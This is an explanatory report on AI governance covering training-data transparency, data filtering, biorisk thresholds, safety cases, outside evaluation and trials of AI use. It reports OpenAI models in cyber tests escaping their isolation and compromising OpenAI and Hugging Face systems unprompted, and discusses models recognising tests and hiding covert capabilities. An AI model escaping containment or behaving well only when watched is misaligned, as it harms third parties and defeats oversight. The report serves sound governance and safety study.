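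The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a much larger haul, including summaries from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab, where two of the checklist's three authors work, has since raised its count to 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one. These are some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, its running list:

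| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the lab scores optional fields as if they were mandatory. Its list of missing summaries is also preliminary. But some omissions are clear without grading. In August the lab found no developer that had named the websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages they had used. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers (the programs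 that collect pages), which site owners need in order to tell the crawlers to stay away.

The jump from no summaries by the leading developers to dozens suggests that the threat of fines at least got companies to publish something. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that on 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for more information. Even complete summaries would not settle most copyright disputes. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) compares current legal instruments and proposals and finds none that requires a developer to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's output.

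### Filtering before training

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. They usually add safeguards after the main training run, but anyone can download a model with open weights and train it further, and attackers can typically undo those safeguards with a few hundred steps of extra training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether filtering the data beforehand would withstand more of this extra training.

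The researchers chose to filter out biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist and passes those with fewer than two, which clears about 92% of documents. In a second stage, a small language model reads the rest and estimates whether each one concerns the unwanted subject. The whole process took less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8% of documents.

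The study trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model, or 0.2% of the European threshold. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, so the study removed questions that other models could guess and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

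O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the most resistant of the older methods but had no such effect on the filtered models.

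Filtering has substantial limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood further training combined with such material. The longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so they hope the cost of good attack data will hinder attackers. The research dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make. They also suspect that filtering works better for precise facts than for behaviour, since other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to misuse.

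The experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep narrow factual knowledge out of a small model. It doesn't show that filtering would do so for a frontier model, which might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary science in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

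### Can anyone check what a model was trained on?

An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot easily check a developer's claim that it removed certain documents from the training data. The usual method, membership inference, relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to a suspect document and to similar documents that could not have been in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024), cited by Reuel et al., found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. This is probably because large models are typically trained on each document only once or a few times, and new documents often share phrases with old ones.

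Sometimes a model repeats a long passage word for word, which is strong evidence that it trained on the passage. But a model can also train on text that nobody manages to extract, so failure to repeat a passage doesn't show that the passage was missing from the training data.

Direct access to the dataset is of limited help in finding particular texts. Shen and colleagues mention a case in which an American court let authors inspect OpenAI's training data. An inspector would naturally search for exact phrases, which would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with small errors. Researchers have got models to reproduce a text even after removing every matching sequence of words from the training data. The models assembled the text from fragments.

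Canary tokens and watermarks are more reliable because the owner adds them before publishing. If a model completes a random string that appeared only in one author's essay, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. These markers cannot help with work already published without them, and a developer can try to remove them.

The most ambitious idea is for the developer to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset before training, then prove mathematically that every training step used only data matching it. Shen and colleagues treat this as a research direction, and much of the work is in reducing the computation enough for the method to work on large models. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer used the fingerprinted dataset, so an inspector would still have to find out what was in it.

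A trustworthy compute meter could help with this, because officials could use the formula for training compute in reverse to estimate how many tokens a model processed. If Meta had declared a dataset of 5 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, instead of 15.6 trillion, an official could ask whether the company had trained on those tokens three times or left two-thirds of its data undeclared. This check would catch a large omission but would miss one as small as a single stolen book.

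### How researchers cleaned LAION-5B

LAION-5B shows what outsiders can do when a dataset is public. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion image web addresses with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched a LAION dataset of image links for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and published the results in December 2023 as *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He used the dataset's safety scores to select the links most likely to lead to such material, then used software to compare the images with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known abuse images. He reported 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organizations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset the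 same month.

LAION published a cleaned version of its dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied hashes of known child sexual abuse images and of links to them. LAION compared these with its own records and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford researchers had identified, without opening the images. Many of the links were probably dead by then.

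LAION's engineers could not have identified child sexual abuse images on their own. In most countries it is a crime to download or possess such images, even for research, so the engineers could not lawfully collect examples, train a detector on them and review its results to count the mistakes. The authorities allow analysts at child-protection bodies to examine the material, and engineers can safely use the hash lists that record those analysts' decisions.

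An ordinary classifier was also unsuitable because the removed links were so rare, about one in 2.6 million. A detector that wrongly flagged only one harmless image in a thousand would have flagged nearly six million, and someone with legal permission would have had to look at them. Hash matching rarely flags harmless images, but it finds only images that an analyst has already seen. It also does nothing about old copies of the dataset or models already trained on it.

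Thiel could carry out his study because LAION had published its list. Outsiders cannot do the same for a commercial developer's private dataset. The European template has a field for the removal of illegal content, but the AI Accountability Lab found that xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention this kind of material there.

### Who labels the data, and for what pay?

Analysts who classify abuse images belong to a much larger workforce that also writes sample answers for language models, chooses the better of two replies, outlines objects in photographs and labels violent text so that filters can recognise it. Cha, Widder and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Could AI Supply Chain Research Shape HCI Inquiries And Vice-Versa?* that researchers should study labour, contracts and infrastructure as parts of an AI system, because they shape what its users experience.

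Data workers' pay varies widely. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI through a contractor took home less than $2 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year if they worked every week. A trade union co-wrote the survey, and its respondents were not a random sample, so it is better evidence that such conditions exist than of how common they are.

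Interviews and fieldwork reveal working conditions that wage figures leave out. The labour rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Africa, Asia and Latin America for *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025). Workers described anxiety, depression and panic attacks after viewing disturbing material. Zhang, Yang and colleagues spent nine months observing AI trainers in China for *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training* (2025). Clients demanded very high accuracy on tasks that often had no clear right answer. Workers did a lot of hidden extra work to settle the ambiguous cases, which harmed their health and reduced their income.

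Zhang and colleagues' findings also matter for data quality. A client who insists on 99% agreement will get it even where careful people disagree, such as on whether a message is a threat, because the workers will learn which answer passes inspection. The labels will then suggest more certainty than the workers had. An engineer could measure the disagreement by keeping every worker's first answer, but only if the client pays for the duplicate work and does not punish people for disagreeing.

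Labelling software could also help check pay by logging working time, including unpaid waiting and rejected tasks, and calculating what each person earns per hour. But as Shen and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from a finished model whether its developer reported workers' pay truthfully. They expect that checks may have to start with complaints from workers or vendors. The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler, but a worker in Nairobi would have to know about it and feel safe using it.

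### Who consented, and who decides what is harmful?

Most people whose words and pictures appear in web datasets never agreed to have them used to train a model. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B and found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some from family blogs that few people had visited. Hash lists could not have found these ordinary, lawful pictures, because no authority keeps a register of family photographs used without permission.

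Developers and website owners mostly rely on opt-outs. A site owner can add a robots.txt file listing pages that crawlers should not visit, and signatories to the EU's voluntary code commit to disclosing how their crawlers treat these files. Ai2's *9 Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models* lists HaveIBeenTrained, a tool people can use to search LAION's data and ask for removal. But the person in a photograph often doesn't own the website and may not know the picture is online. Opting out also doesn't change a model already trained on the picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a model "a container of data" for this reason, citing researchers who extracted training text from ChatGPT in 2023.

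Technical tools can record where an item came from, what licence it had and whether its owner had opted out by the day it was collected. Auditors could then check whether a developer respected those licences and opt-outs. But the records cannot show whether people understood what they were agreeing to, or could have refused without losing access to a service they needed.

Anyone who filters training data must also decide what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues did not try to decide this themselves and used an existing test of biological knowledge as their target. Much of the same knowledge is useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. In a footnote, they suggest that a company that keeps its model private could let trusted users consult the removed material through a separate database; someone would then have to decide which users to trust.

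Filtering training data can also exclude some groups' writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined a well-known dataset whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in White American English. The engineers probably did not intend this disparity, and finding it took a deliberate comparison.

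A developer can repeat that comparison for any filter and measure how much knowledge a model loses as the filter becomes stricter. The measurements would show whom the errors affect, but not how much loss of dialect or virology is acceptable in return for less abuse or a lower risk of a weapon. Legislatures had already defined the offence for the images in LAION-5B, and child-protection analysts had already judged the pictures. But developers themselves define what to exclude and judge the material for most of what they now filter.

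## What can be governed through the model itself?

Officials can find out what a model can do more directly by testing the finished model. If they know only how much compute and which data went into it, they still have to guess. Leading developers organise this testing through safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance how a company will respond if its models become dangerous in particular ways.

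The developer first names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes a capability threshold, the level at which a model would need stronger protection. It then tests each new model against the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer adds safeguards, restricts who may use the model, or does not release it. Outsiders may then check some of this work. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones, since developers don't build safeguards against dangers they haven't identified.

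The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability must also have safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

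Californian and European laws use compute thresholds, and OpenAI covers its duties under them in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold, though its tests could serve as the closer evaluation that Heim wanted such a threshold to trigger.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply to use it.

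Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it summarized in September when it assessed the previous version. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

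Nobody can test for CB-2 directly, because that would mean asking people to develop a new weapon. Anthropic instead gave people other difficult scientific tasks and let them use the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on one about rare-earth elements. Graders scored their reports.

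Mythos 5.2 saved a lot of time. The graders estimated that people without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the reports, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made the work seven or eight times faster by the graders' estimate. Both findings are estimates of what would have happened without the model, not measurements of people who worked without it.

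The ideas were much less impressive. No report in this exercise or earlier ones had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its suggestions were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered, and decided that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

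This decision looks reasonable, because the threshold concerns replacing expert judgement and the model did worst at this in the tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, also agreed with the decision. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold, and he called such assessments "a function of vibes". He also doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. Without a score fixed beforehand, a company whose results rise with each model can decide each time that they have not risen far enough.

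The number of experts involved is another weakness. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, found that the September decision depended mostly on tests with human participants, possibly including fewer than ten experts. The reviewers called for evaluations by third parties. Trials with experts are slow to organise, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only about two months after Mythos 5.1. Automated tests are faster, but the newest one for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May.

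Anthropic's confidence has also varied. In June, it wrote that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good scientific reasons to revise a threshold, but anyone who compares its decisions over a year has to check whether the threshold changed.

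Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic added protections without waiting for a model to cross CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit. Developers would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them, each based on how far a model removes one of the bottlenecks to making a weapon. Outsiders would then at least know what a partial result should lead to.

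### What the safeguards do

Most of the protection comes from software around the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how queries on certain topics were answered by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5, which was released in June. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

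Some of the harmless requests came from biologists. In August, Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it still blocked virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question about a virus, and software that checks only the question can do little to distinguish them. Anthropic addresses this for professional users by vetting their organisations.

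The developer can also prepare for its safeguards to fail. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April assessment of an earlier Mythos model, lists rewards for people who find ways around the filters, controls on who can get an exemption, and security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

### Danger before release, and the safety case

Safeguards for customers do not prevent damage that a model causes before it has customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes such a case from 2026. The company had reduced its models' safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

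At about the same time, early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company announced on 18 August that it was slowing down. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and was rewriting its safety framework. The episode shows that a capability threshold can lead a company to change its plans even when this delays its work. It also shows that the tests themselves need containment, because testers have to let a model attempt dangerous actions to find out the worst it can do.

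In September OpenAI proposed going further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk backed by evidence, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that a training run will not cause a catastrophe. It then divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find and challenge the weakest.

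Anthropic's August risk report has a similar structure. One of its claims is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. In the limitations section, Anthropic concedes that it may underestimate both these abilities and how often models recognise tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, much of the evidence for the report's other claims also loses its force. The structure lets readers see how much depends on this doubt, though it does not resolve it.

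OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's protections among research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training without an internet connection and monitors that automatically stop the job if they detect that a model has reached the internet. It also reports that OpenAI can halt the model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

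These are good claims for a safety case because an inspector could test them, for example by ordering a halt and timing it. It would be much harder to establish whether a manager would order a halt that meant losing an expensive training run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

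### What outsiders can check

Bucknall (2025) said in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk on the technical agenda he helped to write, that outside evaluators need expertise, access to the model, and a way to confirm that it is the model they think it is. How much they can find out depends on the kind of access they have.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
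| Queries to the public product | What an ordinary user can get from it | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off | More of the model's underlying ability | Abilities that the tester's questions do not bring out |
| Permission to train the model further | How easily an attacker could restore or add an ability | How the developer trained it |
| The weights themselves | Signs of knowledge or behaviour that the answers do not reveal | How staff use the model inside the company |
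| Internal records and interviews | How the company tests, uses and protects the model | Whatever the company leaves out |

Before Mythos 5.2 was released, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) tested its ability to do AI research, but did not test it on biology. METR had access through an API (a connection for sending queries from a program), and Anthropic also answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for interview. METR thought the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results testers can verify, but probably could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

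Outside testers can also lack tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR relied partly on trends from earlier models and a little extra evidence from Anthropic to conclude that the new model was roughly as capable as one would expect.

METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and its later report on Anthropic lists the snapshot METR tested as "Model 3 Early". A developer can keep training a model between the outside test and the launch. Minor changes may not matter, but readers depend on the developer to say how much the model changed.

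Comparing hashes is a simple way to check whether two sets of weights are identical. A hash is calculated from the weights and changes completely if even one of them does. The evaluator records the hash during the test, and an inspector with access to the machines that serve customers calculates it again there. Customers see only text, so they can only compare answers. This is much less conclusive, because the same model can give different answers to the same question, and Bucknall notes that results can also vary with the hardware and software. A matching hash also doesn't rule out changes to the filters or the standing instructions, which a developer can make without altering the weights. With Fable 5, the hash of the main model would have been correct even when Opus 4.8 was answering.

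Reuel and colleagues still list verifying a model's properties, and verifying systems that keep changing, as open problems. Outside testing currently depends on agreements that developers can refuse, and testers' disagreement with a developer may have no effect. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a separate threshold for AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI had made such research inside the company about 1.9 times faster, but the decision stood.

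Developers are also more open about what their systems can do than about the systems' risks and impact. Bucknall cites a transparency index in which developers scored 89% on average for reporting capabilities, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for impact. He suggests that the last score may be so low partly because developers themselves lack good ways to measure impact.

### Protecting the weights and removing knowledge

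A developer can filter queries, vet customers and close accounts only while it controls the weights. A thief who copies them can run the model with none of these protections. Barnett puts the size of the top open models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, giving security staff much longer to notice. A cap does not stop an employee with a portable drive, so the developer also has to limit who can reach the machines.

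Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, a technique called machine unlearning. One common method trains the model a little further, adjusting its weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on text to keep − λ × error on text to forget

The first term preserves the model's general ability. Because of the minus sign, the quantity also falls when the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text, such as papers on a dangerous virus. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much forgetting counts. Setting it too high also removes useful knowledge of biology, while setting it too low leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in the model.

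The formula measures what the model predicts, not what it has stored, so a model can satisfy it by suppressing the knowledge. An attacker with the weights may then be able to restore it with a short period of training. Unlearning is useful as an additional barrier in a model that the developer hosts, but it is a poor reason to release the weights of a dangerous one. Filtering the training data was much more resistant to such retraining in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but a developer has to choose it before training begins.

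### Is safety a property of the model?

All these methods assume that a developer can make AI safer by working on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety by considering the model alone, because the answer depends on where and how people use it.

Their best-known example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Suppose someone asks a model to write an email telling an employee that a deadline has moved and that she should open the attached schedule. Her manager might send the same message. The email is harmful if the attachment contains malicious software, but the model receives only the request for the text. A developer could stop the model from writing such emails only by also stopping it from writing much ordinary office correspondence.

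Better training cannot solve this problem, because the missing information is not in the request. The email provider has more information, since it can scan the attachment, check the sender and notice that thousands of people have received the same message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that making models refuse more reliably, restricting open models or finding the right compute threshold can have only a limited effect. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

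Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. This is a mild rebuttal, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for exceptions. It is harder to say how much those exceptions matter, but they may matter a great deal for the worst risks.

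A workable design for a new pathogen is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, because few people have a legitimate need for it and a single misuse could kill an enormous number of people. Defences after the model has answered are also much weaker than they are for phishing. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't, and nobody monitors private laboratories the way email providers monitor messages. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them, watch how people use them or close anyone's account, so it must build in any protections before release.

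Anthropic's two products give some support to each side. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, yet the company considers only one of them fit for the general public. They differ in their filters and in how Anthropic vets customers, so safety here is not a property of the weights alone. But Anthropic needs the filters because of what the weights can do, and it could not apply them if it published the weights. Capability belongs largely to the model, though tools and instructions can increase it, and safety depends on both that capability and the setting in which the model is used.

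Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore fits risks where the harmful output looks harmless and someone downstream is better placed to stop it, such as phishing, most scams and much political manipulation. It also fits the benefits office, where the harm to a claimant depends on staffing and appeals that no test of the model would cover. The reply fits biological weapons and other harms that are rare, extreme and hard to stop later, and it is strongest for open weights. The reply also fits the incident at OpenAI, where the models did damage before anyone had put them to use, so a rule about their uses would have come too late.

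Cybersecurity falls between the two. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask a model for the same analysis, so the model's developer has to find out who is asking. But the owner of the vulnerable software can also repair it, which makes the analysis useless to the criminal. In October 2026 OpenAI asked governments to require model developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control.

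## Do tests of a model predict what happens when people use it?

The tests in developers' safety frameworks mostly measure what a model can do. If safety also depends on where and how people use the model, those tests could poorly predict what happens when patients, students or office workers use it. Researchers have begun to check this with randomised trials, which decide by chance who gets the AI, so a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the AI rather than from the kind of people who choose to use it.

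*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluations into three layers. Capability evaluations examine an AI system and its components, for example by counting its mistakes on a fixed set of questions. Human interaction evaluations examine people using the system, including whether it works for them and whether it has unintended effects on them. Systemic impact evaluations examine the larger systems around it, from a single hospital to the whole economy.

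At the benefits office, a capability evaluation would check whether the model states the rules correctly. A human interaction evaluation would check whether claimants who read its answers then file the right claims. A systemic evaluation would check whether more or fewer eligible people across the city receive their money. The model could state every rule correctly while claimants misunderstood it. It could also help every claimant who used it while people without internet access fell further behind.

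Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, also collected every evaluation of a generative AI system that they or their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most were capability evaluations, and the team called the other two kinds "rare". Three-quarters of the evaluations covered only text. The team suggested that the imbalance partly reflected what developers publish when they announce a large model. Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so the present balance is unknown, but several large trials of human interaction have appeared since.

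### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues' randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, compared how well large language models (LLMs) identify medical conditions alone with how well people do when using them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises the trial, which had 1,298 participants from the general public. The models alone named the right condition 94.9% of the time, while people who consulted them did so less than 34.5% of the time.

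A health service that chose a chatbot based on the higher figure would expect nearly three times as many correct answers as its patients would reach. Both tests used the same models, so a weaker model cannot explain the drop. Something went wrong when people used the models. They may have left out a symptom, misunderstood the reply or not believed it. The two percentages alone don't show whether the chatbots helped, which would require a comparison with people who had no chatbot.

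*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* traces the problem to the start of the conversation. An exam question comes with the important facts already picked out, but a patient with a headache may not mention a stiff neck because she doesn't know it matters. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and states its uncertainty about how urgent the case is. These are still tests of a model, but they are closer to what a patient needs from it.

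A model can also look worse in a test than in use. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues that tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, on written cases instead of patients. The product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared that study's restrictive format with messages written the way patients write, using five leading models and 17 scenarios. Changing only the answer format could move a model's score on a single case between 0% and 100%. Much of the apparent weakness in natural conversation arose when the models' free prose was converted into a fixed scale of urgency. A model's answers and its users' answers therefore have to be marked in the same way, or part of the gap between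 their scores may come from the marking.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' trial with newer models. The nearest large study is *SymptomAI* (2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States to one of five versions of an AI symptom checker. It tested whether versions instructed to ask follow-up questions would identify the cause of people's symptoms more accurately than one that let the user lead. Clinicians judged the AI's list of possible causes, so the study can show whether better questions draw out better information, but not whether people understood the list or acted sensibly on it.

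### Novices in a laboratory

Developers worried about biological weapons need to know whether a model that scores well on a biology test also helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They had up to eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks without human guidance. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

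Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, but the large advantage they expected from AI did not appear.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as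 likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Records of participants' activity help explain the weak result. The models often gave wrong technical details, which novices have trouble noticing. Two in five of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. People who used the models more did no better on the one task that enough people completed to allow a comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

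Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Their participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI, and the models they tested were from mid-2025. Newer models may help more, as the graders' estimates for Mythos 5.2 suggest, though its users were doing different tasks.

### AI tutors

More trials have been run in schools and universities than in any other setting, and their results conflict. Education researchers report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 54th percentile.

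Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms, chosen at random within each school and grade, used a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Students in these classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could range from negligible to very large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most.

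Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside firm to write and run the examinations. The trial also lost some students. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record their trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the "balance panel".

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Students who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, in their daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints instead of answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than in grades that kept their usual remedial teaching. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without an AI tutor had found similar gains for the same amount of practice.

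Nearly all students tried the tutor, Khanmigo, at least once, but they mostly ignored it. The median student messaged it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A test of Khanmigo's explanations could not have revealed that the students who needed them rarely asked for them.

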